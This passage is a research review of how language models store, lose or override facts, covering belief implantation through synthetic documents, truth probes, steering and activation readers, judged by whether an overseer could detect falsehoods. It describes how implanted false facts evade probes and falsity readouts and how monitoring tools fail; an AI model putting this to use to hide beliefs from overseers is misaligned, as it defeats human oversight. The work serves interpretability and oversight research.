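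The results for system prompts complicate that interpretation. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so whatever the model had stored about cakes was still there, and the prompted models often returned to the truth when challenged. Yet the probe also classified their implanted facts as true and the originals as false. A standard probe seems to track what a model treats as true in the current context, so scoring 1937 as true and 1934 as false doesn't show that 1934 is gone from the model.

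A lie detector would be no better suited to the problem, because it targets what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) accepts training as evidence that a model believes a claim if the model could only have done well in that training by taking the claim as true. By that standard, a model trained to believe 1937 is not lying when it gives 1937, so even a perfect detector would not flag the answer.

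### A stricter probe, and the labels it needs

A probe trained on ordinary facts may not detect a subtler sign that distinguishes implanted falsehoods. To look for one, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on correctly labeled statements about 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject.

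The implanted true facts are an important control. Without them, a probe could succeed just by noticing that a claim came from synthetic documents.

This probe classified the egregious and subtle falsehoods as false. It missed every false event dated after the model's training text ended, and three of the five dated before. For the falsehoods it missed, the researchers found no single weighted sum of that layer's activations that works for the other facts and also separates the falsehood from true statements.

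An overseer usually couldn't build such a probe, because catching one implanted falsehood required 19 others that the researchers had already labelled as false. Somebody who could supply those labels would know which falsehoods had entered the model, and how. An audit could sometimes provide such labels. If it had found a dozen wrong dates from one careless website, the model's activations for those dates might help to find the rest. But an overseer who trusts the website would label all of its dates as true, and train the probe to accept them.

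Even when the probe succeeds, the model may not disbelieve the claim. Slocum and colleagues broke one of these probes down into recognisable features. Some were for truth and falsehood, but others respond to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal a statement is. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have partly detected the documents' style.

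Another version of the test supports this suspicion. When the researchers removed the implanted true facts from the probe's training data, the probe identified more of the false events from before the cut-off, as expected if it was now partly detecting whether a claim had been implanted. It still classified some of those events, and all of the false events from after the cut-off, as true.

### Whether the original fact survives

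If a model that learned the truth first always kept it somewhere, a good enough probe could recover it. The results for egregious facts seem to fit this idea, since the model had learned real physics thoroughly and the stricter probe picked out the false version. The false events from after the cut-off also fit, because the model had no truth to recover.

The training text contained accurate reports of the earlier events, yet probes still missed three of the five false versions. Five facts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that probes do not always expose a falsehood when the model has read the truth.

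Several explanations are possible. An 8-billion-parameter model may never have stored a golfer's decision, even if the news reports were in its training text. The new documents may have overwritten what it had stored. Or the true version may still be there, because the stricter probe only checks whether the false claim looks different from true ones and doesn't search for the original. Plausibility also explains the pattern about as well as prior knowledge does, since the egregious claims were both the least plausible and the most strongly contradicted by prior knowledge.

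Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tracked how models changed from a true answer to a false one during training. They continued training four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-known facts. Some of the text gave a plausible wrong answer, for example that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, and was written in the style of an encyclopedia, a news report, a forum post, a social media caption or an academic paper.

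When the false examples made up 10% of the new text, the models gave the planted answer 21–28% of the time. At 50%, most of the models gave it more than 60% of the time, and at 90% or above the rate was 79–91%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The 3-billion-parameter model was the most resistant, and the largest model was the most susceptible when nearly all of the text was false.

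Some well-known facts were among the easiest to change, including which animal runs fastest and what golfers call a score of one under par. The year of a deadly influenza epidemic was harder to change. This doesn't match Slocum and colleagues' results, where falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge were the hardest to implant. But Churina and colleagues chose all their wrong answers to be believable, so a tiger as the fastest animal may be closer to a subtle falsehood than to an egregious one.

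The models' answers also became less ambiguous as the share of false text rose. In the 3-billion-parameter model, ambiguous answers fell from 35% to 15%. Churina and colleagues take this as a sign that the new text overwrites the original fact instead of just creating doubt about it. But a model that stores both answers and consistently gives the stronger one could behave the same way, as in the example of the stop sign and the yield sign.

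### Looking for the truth in the early layers

With a language model, unlike a witness, researchers can compare the answers at different stages of processing. Churina and colleagues used the logit lens at every layer to see where the wrong answer overtook the right one. For a question about a striped animal related to the horse, "zebra" was still ahead in the early layers of the altered model, and "okapi" overtook it at about layer 9. For the fastest animal, "cheetah" was ahead until about layer 26, when "tiger" overtook it.

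The cheetah example is questionable evidence that a truth survives in the earlier layers, where an overseer could read it. The preference for "cheetah" was already very strong at the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each token separately and has not yet combined them. The researchers took their reading at the last token of the prompt, whose activations at that stage contain nothing about animals or speed. So the preference there can't come from knowledge of which animal runs fastest. It may be an accident of how the model represents the two words, and the same could be true of the "zebra" reading in the first few layers.

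The two questions are also only examples, and the method compares just the first token of each answer. A fairer test would include many facts and control questions whose answer is neither animal.

Comparing a model's answers to different wordings of a question provides better evidence that the truth can survive. Churina and colleagues asked for the same fact in ten formats. Some formats, such as completing a sentence or judging a negated statement, produced the false answer once 10% of the text was false. A multiple-choice question didn't produce it until 90%, and a direct question until 100%. At the levels in between, the model gave the false answer to one wording and the true answer to another, so it must still have stored the truth in some form. An overseer could notice such a disagreement without knowing the right answer, but couldn't tell from it which answer was right.

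### A flag that goes missing for one fact

Models often seem to represent a statement as false internally even while processing or repeating it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured this with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how middle-layer activations will affect the final output. They recorded how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" showed up in the middle layers at each token of a response.

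Researchers trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. Words indicating falsity showed up clearly when a copy processed text asserting a false fact it had not been trained on, as they did in the original model, but not when it dealt with the false fact it had been trained on.

That is about the worst result an overseer could get from a working instrument. The readout passes every check on other falsehoods, which gives the overseer good reason to trust it, and then gives no warning about the one that matters. (It counts only words to do with falsity, so it can't show whether the original fact is still stored.)

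Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model to believe whatever false fact they placed in a tag in its prompt. The training documents covered many different false facts, and each document was preceded by its fact in the tag. On simple questions about new facts, the original model acted on the false fact without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time. After training on 10,000 facts, it did so 86% of the time. The falsity readout for these facts was about as low as for true ones. The new facts were not in the model's parameters, so the readout can be low even when the model hasn't stored the falsehood there.

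In one version of the experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for never mentioning the tag. They acknowledge that this could train it to omit the tag without changing its beliefs, which makes its behaviour a less reliable measure of belief. The models were also small, and a more capable one might be better at detecting when a claim in its prompt conflicts with its knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented places such as the "Ondari River". The copies trained on a single false fact became worse at telling the difference, although their scores on three standard tests of ability stayed about the same. An overseer could take such a drop as a sign that somebody had tampered with a model, but couldn't tell from it which fact was false.

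Other clues can reveal an implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues found that when they asked a model whether it had any surprising beliefs, it often mentioned the implanted one, probably because the synthetic documents had described the claim as surprising. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that a developer who has kept an earlier copy of the model can often identify the subject of the new documents by comparing the two models' activations on unrelated text. Both clues depend on somebody having added a large batch of similar documents late in training. A wrong date that a model learned from a dozen websites scattered through its training data would probably leave neither clue.

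## Studies of ordinary errors in unmodified models

Most language model errors arise without anyone planting them. If a model says that someone's father was called John when he was called James, it may never have stored the name, may have stored the wrong one, or may have stored the right one and failed to produce it. Researchers have to classify such errors afterwards, using the model's behaviour and activations.

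### Sorting errors by what the model relied on

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted errors by whether they came from something the model had learned about the subject of the question. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it makes an associated error. Obama was born in Honolulu, but many documents mention him and Chicago together, and the model has learned that connection. If the model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and completes the same sentence about her with "Portland", a plausible city that it has not learned to connect with her, it makes an unassociated error.

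The sorting method relies on earlier research into how models recall facts correctly. In the early layers, the activations at the words naming the subject gather what the model has stored about it. In the middle layers, attention (the mechanism that moves information from one word's activations to another's) carries this information to the last word of the prompt. The later layers then pick out the attribute that completes the prompt.

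Cheang and colleagues therefore blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. A larger change means that the answer depended more on what the model had stored about that person and less on what it would have said about anybody. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average amount of information that a word drawn from one of the two sets of probabilities gives about which set it came from. It ranges from 0 bits, if the sets are identical, to 1 bit, if they have no words in common. They called an error associated if its change was above the average for the model's correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

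The Obama and Johnston sentences only illustrate the idea. The test questions asked for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of the 12,293 questions correctly. It made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. For Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, the share was 14%.

These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Because the threshold is an average, some correct answers also fall below it, and the model presumably recalled many of those normally. Some errors just below the threshold probably also came from something the model had stored. The change in probabilities is a matter of degree, and a lower threshold would raise the 16%.

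Associated errors are also much more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, Llama gave 5% correct answers, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of errors in the least-viewed group and 29% in the most-viewed group. Users probably ask about famous people more often than obscure ones.

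Under this scheme, a model that has stored 1937 as the opening year of the Wenlow Bridge makes an associated error when it says 1937, because the answer depends on the bridge's name. If the model has stored nothing about the bridge, its error is unassociated. But the associated group also includes cases like Obama's, where the model may well have stored "Honolulu" too, so the scheme doesn't separate models that have stored only a falsehood from those that have also stored the truth.

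### What the probes detected

Cheang and colleagues then trained several detectors to tell errors from correct answers. Each training set contained 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of a single type, and each test set contained 200 of each.

| What the detector used | Unassociated errors, Llama | Associated errors, Llama | Unassociated errors, Mistral | Associated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
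| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention from the last word to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last word | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The figures are AUROCs. All the detectors did well on unassociated errors. On associated errors, the probes did only somewhat better than guessing, and the answer's probability and the subject's popularity did not help detect them.

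Cheang and colleagues' explanation is that the probes mostly detect whether the model is recalling something, true or false. When little information arrives from the subject's name, the activations at the last word mainly reflect the wording of the question, so they are similar across unassociated errors. When the model does recall something about the subject, the activations vary with the person, as much for associated errors as for correct answers. Rissman and colleagues found something similar in people. Brain scans showed whether a face seemed familiar to someone much better than whether they had really seen it.

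The sorting rule produces part of this pattern. Cheang and colleagues selected the unassociated errors for their weak dependence on the subject, so a probe could spot them by that weakness alone. They acknowledge that the attention results follow from their sorting, and add that interfering with the activations of the subject or the last word gave similar results. The rule also affects the associated errors, all of which depend on the subject more than correct answers do on average. A trained probe could exploit that difference, so even the 0.69 may partly reflect the selection rather than any representation of truth.

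An AUROC of 0.69 is poor for detecting errors. At one cut-off, the best probe caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Applied to all of Llama's associated errors and correct answers, those rates would mean about 845 errors caught and 1,125 correct answers wrongly flagged.

Training the model to refuse questions ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had got right. Among questions not used in training, it then refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Its refusals evidently did not separate associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead hardly helped, as the model then refused only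 33% of new ones.

All of these results come from having two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, complete short sentences one at a time. The sentences covered four kinds of fact about people. Cheang and colleagues did not prompt the models to state their confidence, and neither model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

### Errors that remain as models grow

Some evidence about the effect of model size comes from a related type of error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as self-consistent if the model gives it as its main answer and repeats it in all 15 further replies generated with some randomness. On science questions, errors that varied from reply to reply became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

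Self-consistent errors were also harder to detect. Across four models and two sets of questions, probes scored 0.75–0.86 on them and 0.86–0.96 on varying errors. A method that looks for disagreement between replies did no better than guessing on most self-consistent errors, since the model repeats the same wrong answer.

The probes did better here than on Cheang and colleagues' associated errors. One likely reason is that a model with no stored answer can still make the same plausible guess every time, and a probe may detect that the model is guessing.

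Tan and colleagues improved detection by feeding the answer to a second model and probing that model's activations as well. This works because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. In one test, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B's own activations scored 0.83, and a probe on those of the much larger Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.87. The best combination of the two gave no weight to the smaller model's activations. So the gain came from what the other model had learned, and it would disappear if both models had learned the same error from the same websites.

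*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. These scores come from standard benchmarks, and a probe can succeed on some of them without detecting truth. A probe of the same style scored 0.65 on a harder set of questions about scientists.

### How much frontier models store but fail to recall

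Calderon and colleagues started with a set of facts and tested whether models had encoded each one and could recall it. On their benchmark, WikiProfile, the strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when answering without thinking.

Calderon and colleagues tested encoding with the original Wikipedia passage, and knowing with four questions that omitted the passage. A model gave eight replies to each question and passed if more than half of the gradable replies were right. They then used the results to assign each fact a profile. The figures below are percentages of facts.

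| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not known even with thinking | Known only with thinking | Known without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

(The remainder, under 1% in each row, are facts that failed the encoding test but that the model got right with thinking.)

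Larger models had stored far more facts but still failed to recall many of them. GPT-5 had encoded about three quarters of the facts it could not produce even with thinking. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and they have probably stored at least as much.

Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 85% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63% of the rare ones. So when a frontier model gives a wrong answer about something obscure, an overseer can't assume that it never stored the right one.

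The test for knowing a fact is much stricter than the test for storing it, which widens the gap between the two. A model that fails only a reversed question doesn't count as knowing the fact. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reversed ones for 74%, so someone who asks a direct question will get the stored fact more often than the headline figure suggests. But the result doesn't depend on setting the pass mark at one half, because frontier models still passed the encoding test for nearly all the facts when the mark was 0.99.

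Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking helps models to produce facts that they otherwise can't:

- **Variety:** thinking makes replies more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck.
- **Inference:** the model works the answer out from other facts.
- **Recall:** thinking brings back an answer that the model has stored.

Luck doesn't fit the results for models trained to think before they answer, because their correct answers became more consistent. It does fit the results for the Gemma models, which wrote out reasoning only because the prompt told them to. They answered more questions correctly at least once, but did so less reliably. It is harder to rule out that models inferred the answers. Thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts that models had not encoded, against 40–65% of the encoded ones, which suggests that it mostly retrieves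 stored answers. But a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. Calderon and colleagues favour recall because each question concerns a single simple fact and needs no chain of reasoning.

Thinking also made models lose some facts they had recalled without it. An overseer who doesn't know the truth therefore can't check whether a changed answer is better or worse.

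### How both studies can be right

Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that reading a model's activations won't expose many of its errors, because the model recalls those falsehoods in the same way it recalls facts. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that the model usually does encode the truth and that better questions would elicit it. These conclusions seem to conflict, but the two studies examined different models and different facts.

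The models in the first study were small. The models closest to them in size on WikiProfile, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, had failed to encode 57% and 35% of the facts, so many of the unassociated errors that probes detected well were probably gaps in knowledge. Frontier models have fewer such gaps, so a larger share of their errors may be of the kinds that probes detect poorly. Tan and colleagues' finding that varying errors become less common as models get larger, while self-consistent ones persist, supports this, but none of these studies sorted a frontier model's errors by attention.

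The choice of facts matters even more. Besides relying on a trusted source, Calderon and colleagues kept only facts with a single clear answer, using a language model with web search to discard any question for which it found several. This makes the grading reliable, but it also removes the facts on which sources disagree, which are the ones most likely to leave a model with a falsehood. If Wikipedia gave 1937 for the Wenlow Bridge and every other website agreed, the benchmark would keep the question and mark 1937 as correct, even if it was wrong. The finding that 95–98% of these facts were encoded is therefore weak evidence of how many falsehoods a model has stored, or how it behaves on subjects where its sources were poor.

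An error can also fall under both schemes. A model that completes the Wikipedia passage with "Honolulu" but answers "Chicago" to a bare question has encoded the truth and made an associated error. For such errors, Calderon and colleagues' advice is sound, and asking in several ways or letting the model think may be enough to recover the truth. But nobody can tell from the answer "Chicago" alone whether the model has encoded "Honolulu".

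Repeated questioning can partly test what a model has stored. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly under any equivalent wording or change of settings, without added hints. A correct answer is good evidence that the model has stored something, although a guess will sometimes be right given enough attempts. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The test also requires someone who already knows the correct answer.

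### When a stored truth loses to a stronger association

Two studies from 2026 directly tested whether models get things wrong despite having the facts they need. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions that each asked a model which of two similar scientists matched a description. All but one detail fitted both scientists. For example, a model might have to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the physicist who taught at a university, made major contributions to modern physics and did *not* formulate special relativity. The models had no web access and saw only the description and the two names.

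Error rates ran from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive detail in two separate questions, one for each scientist. The models answered both correctly in 36–80% of the error cases, depending on the model and how much it reasoned, and got both wrong in at most 5.5%. When the prompt included the two scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings produced no errors.

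So these models often had the relevant facts but failed to use them. The exact shares won't apply to everyday use, because Hu and colleagues designed the questions to elicit the wrong choice. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have raised its score.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from specific links, such as a strong association between one scientist and a particular university or prize. A general preference for famous names doesn't explain them. The wrong scientist was the better-known one in 61% of questions, but every model made fewer errors on those. This makes the errors harder to correct, because an overseer could adjust for a general bias toward fame but can't list every link a model has learned.

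In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested where such links come from. They invented 50 pairs of people. The two people in each pair shared four facts and were distinguished by a fifth. The researchers then trained three small models further on text about these people, varying how much more often the text linked one of the shared facts to one person than to the other. The more lopsided the text, the more a question mentioning that fact pushed the models toward the person linked to it more often. The fact was equally true of both people, so only repetition could have produced the preference. The effect was about ten times as large in Ministral 3 as in Llama 3.2.

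A model could store both dates for the Wenlow Bridge in the same way and give 1937 because more documents repeated it. The truth would then be recoverable in principle, and Tong and colleagues found a way to look for signs of it. They removed the keyword in a question that most influenced the model's answer. The model often switched to the right answer if its original answer was wrong, but usually became unsure if the original was right. A classifier trained on these reactions had an AUROC of 0.91 on questions for which Llama 3.1 8B had the necessary facts and 0.79 on the full set. Standard probes of the activations had AUROCs of 0.57–0.73 and 0.57–0.66, respectively.

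The keyword method works better than the probes because it tests which evidence an answer depends on. However, it needs two candidate answers to compare and labelled errors to train on. It also needs the truth to be in the model, and it scored lower on the full set because the truth was missing for some of those questions. Checking the answers against complete profiles of the scientists did much better, with an AUROC of 0.99.

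Tong and colleagues also estimated how often different failures occur. On TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, they attributed 48% of errors to wrong knowledge, 37% to missing knowledge and 11% to a misleading association overriding a truth the model possessed. On the scientist questions, wrong knowledge accounted for 5% and misleading associations for 35%. They warn that the labels are rough and that the two sets of percentages are not strictly comparable. Even so, the TriviaQA figures are a good reason not to assume that most ordinary errors, at least in small models, occur even though the model knows the truth.

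### Flagging an error without correcting it

A probe that can separate right answers from wrong ones might also help correct the wrong ones. The probe identifies a direction in the model's activations that runs from "wrong" to "right". A researcher could add some of that direction to the activations while the model is answering, a technique called steering, and see whether wrong answers become right.

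Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether steering could correct wrong answers in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using 500 TriviaQA questions. They took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers and added it at one layer, just before the model began to reply. They tried six strengths, three in each direction. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

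The probes were mediocre, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. For the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability a model gave to its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did. The gap was largest for Pythia 6.9B, where the probe scored 0.66 and the answer probabilities scored 0.76. The probe's one advantage was that it could warn of a likely error before the model had written a word, so an overseer could have the model look something up first.

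Roy and colleagues suggest that steering may have failed because the direction accompanies errors without causing them, or because their steering method was too crude. Many of the models may also have had no right answer to be steered toward. GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the seven, got 13% of the questions right and had presumably never stored most of the other answers. Roy and colleagues didn't separate errors where the model had stored the fact from errors where it hadn't. It is also a little surprising that steering corrected no errors at all, since changing enough answers should make a few of them right by chance. The steering may have left most answers unchanged or garbled them.

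*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separated two types of error in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first type, a model consistently gave a fact correctly when asked directly, but got it wrong under another prompt with the same meaning. In the second, the model consistently failed to produce the fact. Steering reduced errors of the first type by up to 22%, but improved results by less than 8% where the model seemed to lack the fact.

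Steering can therefore correct some errors, but a reduction of at most 22% leaves most of them in place, even when the model has the right answer. Simhi and colleagues also found errors that a model made with high certainty despite having the correct knowledge. Methods that seemed to reduce errors well on average did especially badly on these.

Steering can only strengthen what is already in the model. If the model stores both 1934 and 1937 for the Wenlow Bridge, steering in the right direction might make it output 1934. If it stores only 1937, steering could at most stop the model from outputting 1937, and a developer would first need a reason to try. A probe is unlikely to provide one, because a model recalling a false date looks much like one recalling a true date.

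## Tests of whether the answer comes from the model or from the reader

Suppose a model always outputs 1937 as the year the Wenlow Bridge opened, but a tool that reads its activations returns the correct year, 1934. The tool may have found that date in the activations, or it may have learned it somewhere else. If it learned the date somewhere else, it would return 1934 even if the model had stored only 1937, and an overseer who trusted it would wrongly conclude that the model was hiding something.

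A reading tool can introduce an answer through its training labels, the rule it uses to search for truth, or its own knowledge of the world. A leading question can likewise introduce an answer into a witness's account, as in the stop-sign experiment. The test data can also reveal the answer. To check for these problems, researchers remove or change what the model contributes and see whether the reading changes.

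### Labels that a probe can memorise

A probe may simply memorise which label goes with which name. Suppose a researcher trains one to judge, from a model's activations, whether a sentence is about a bridge that opened before 1936. The training sentences cover 100 bridges. In the test, 80% of the sentences mention one of those bridges and 20% mention new ones. A probe that has only memorised the 100 names gets the first group right and guesses on the second, so it scores

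0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

That score suggests that the activations contain opening dates, but the probe could have memorised the researcher's labels instead. To check, the researcher tosses a coin for each bridge, labels every sentence about that bridge with the result, and trains a new probe of the same kind. The model can't have stored the results of these tosses. If the new probe also scores 90%, the original score is no evidence that the activations contain any dates. If it scores 55%, this kind of probe is bad at memorising, and most of the original score must have come from something in the activations.

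Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as "noun" and "verb". In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
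|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest could have learned nearly any set of labels. Selectivity can also affect conclusions about where a model stores something. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their labels.

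Researchers can adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it reach the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

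A high score on random labels is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74% accuracy on random labels for a method that had looked highly selective by other measures. The probe may have memorised the labels, but such labels are also easy to learn from activations that clearly identify each word.

Comparing a probe's performance on real and random labels also can't show whether the real labels are consistently wrong. If a researcher takes opening dates from the same websites that gave the model wrong dates, the probe will learn those dates but not the random labels, so it will have high selectivity and pass the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely represents the target property. It would be safer to call it a sign that the model represents something that matches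 the labels.

Another control applies the same method to a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives one such result, for metrics that score how well people or other models can make sense of the features a sparse autoencoder finds. A random network still passes along information about the words in its input, so a tool can find a "bridge" feature in a network that has learned nothing about bridges. A truth probe that worked equally well on a random network would be getting its answers from the text or the labels. If it worked only on the trained network, it would be detecting something the model had learned, which could still be a falsehood.

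### A character's opinion in place of the truth

Contrast-consistent search uses no labels, so it can't overfit to them. It finds something in the activations using only the requirement that opposite answers get opposite scores. Vikrant Varma explained how this can go wrong in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about research at Google DeepMind.

The researchers added an irrelevant character called Alice to the text. In one test, each prompt contained a film review and Alice's opinion on whether it was positive, which was unrelated to the review's content. Alice's opinion separated the activations much more clearly than the review's real sentiment did. In another test, the question was whether a short text was about a company or another topic, such as an animal. Alice, now an anti-capitalist, never answered correctly about companies but always did about other topics.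 About half of the probes learned to track Alice's answers instead of the truth.

Alice's answers satisfy the search rule as well as true answers do, because Alice also says either "yes" or "no". A probe for truth and a probe for Alice's opinion give identical results on every topic except companies, so accuracy on the other topics can't distinguish them. The researchers could detect the problem only because they had decided in advance which topic Alice would get wrong.

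Adding such a character is therefore the control. A probe passes if it identifies the companies correctly regardless of Alice's view. Passing shows that the probe isn't tracking her view, but it could still be tracking one that nobody wrote into the test, such as that of a typical website.

Only about half of the probes tracked Alice's opinion, so training several and comparing them would have shown that the method did not always find the same thing. This check needs no labels, but it fails if every probe tracks the same wrong opinion.

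### Readers with knowledge of their own

A probe returns a single score, but an overseer may want to ask open questions about a model's activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer them. This reader was a copy of the model under study (the target), and its input was the target's activations and a question about them. To produce training examples, they gave the target an instruction such as "Be a pirate", followed by an ordinary question such as "What color is the sky?" They then trained the reader on the resulting activations to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate".

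The activations at the words "Be a pirate" still identify those words, so the reader could have recovered the instruction directly from them. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes supplied only the activations from the question about the sky, which retain some information about the instruction.

A second shortcut is harder to remove, because the reader is a language model and can answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested whether such readers provide information available only from inside the target model. On questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses, a LatentQA reader was right 64% of the time. The same model also scored 64% when given the original text instead of activations. A different model scored 68% with the text and 61% with activations.

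Those questions can't show where an answer came from, because both models have learned about currencies. Li and colleagues therefore invented people, along with their countries, foods and games, and controlled which model learned about them. The figures below are the LatentQA reader's average accuracy across six kinds of fact.

| Which model had learned the invented facts | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|
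| Target only | 0% |
| Target and reader | 24% |
| Reader only | 27% |

The reader did about as well when the target contained none of the facts as when both models contained them. If it were translating the target's activations, it would score well in the first row and zero in the last. The last two rows come from a version of the test with at most ten possible answers to each question, so guessing probably accounts for part of those scores. The models were also small, with 8 billion parameters.

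As in the false alarm over the Wenlow Bridge, a reader that has learned the year 1934 from an old newspaper can output it even when the target has stored only 1937 or no year.

Broader training seems to help. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers on about a million examples, many of which required predicting the words before or after a given point in a text. They tested a reader on the 20 "Taboo" models, using replies that didn't reveal the secret word. The reader named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method based on activations. Always guessing the same word would be right for at most one of the 20 models, or 5%, and the reader hadn't been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. Some of its answers must therefore have come from the Taboo models.

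### Taking the activations away

The simplest way to test whether an answer comes from the reader's own knowledge is to ask the reader the same question without giving it any activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) did this in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, with Chinese models that give false answers on politically censored topics. The reader's answers were at least as good without the activations. The reader was built from a model in the same family, so it already contained the censored facts.

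A reader can pass that test even if it uses the activations only to reconstruct the nearby text, which an overseer could have read directly. To check for this, the researchers gave a model puzzles with or without a crucial piece of information, then forced it to write the same words at the point where they read its activations. A reader that detected the model's confusion should have responded differently to the two versions. The reader they tested gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing.

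The same readers did better on some other tasks, such as detecting a slight change that researchers had made to a model's activations before it showed up in the model's writing. A conference version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations and tasks that the reader can't solve from nearby text. A reader that passed both tests would be using something inside the model, although what it found could still be false.

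Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think some of these results are too pessimistic. They found that readers built from Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for flattery, the original reader's accuracy was 50%, but ranking cases by how strongly it leaned toward "Yes" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The bias toward "No" can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Jakkli and colleagues had already used AUROC for their own flattery test and got 0.55–0.60.

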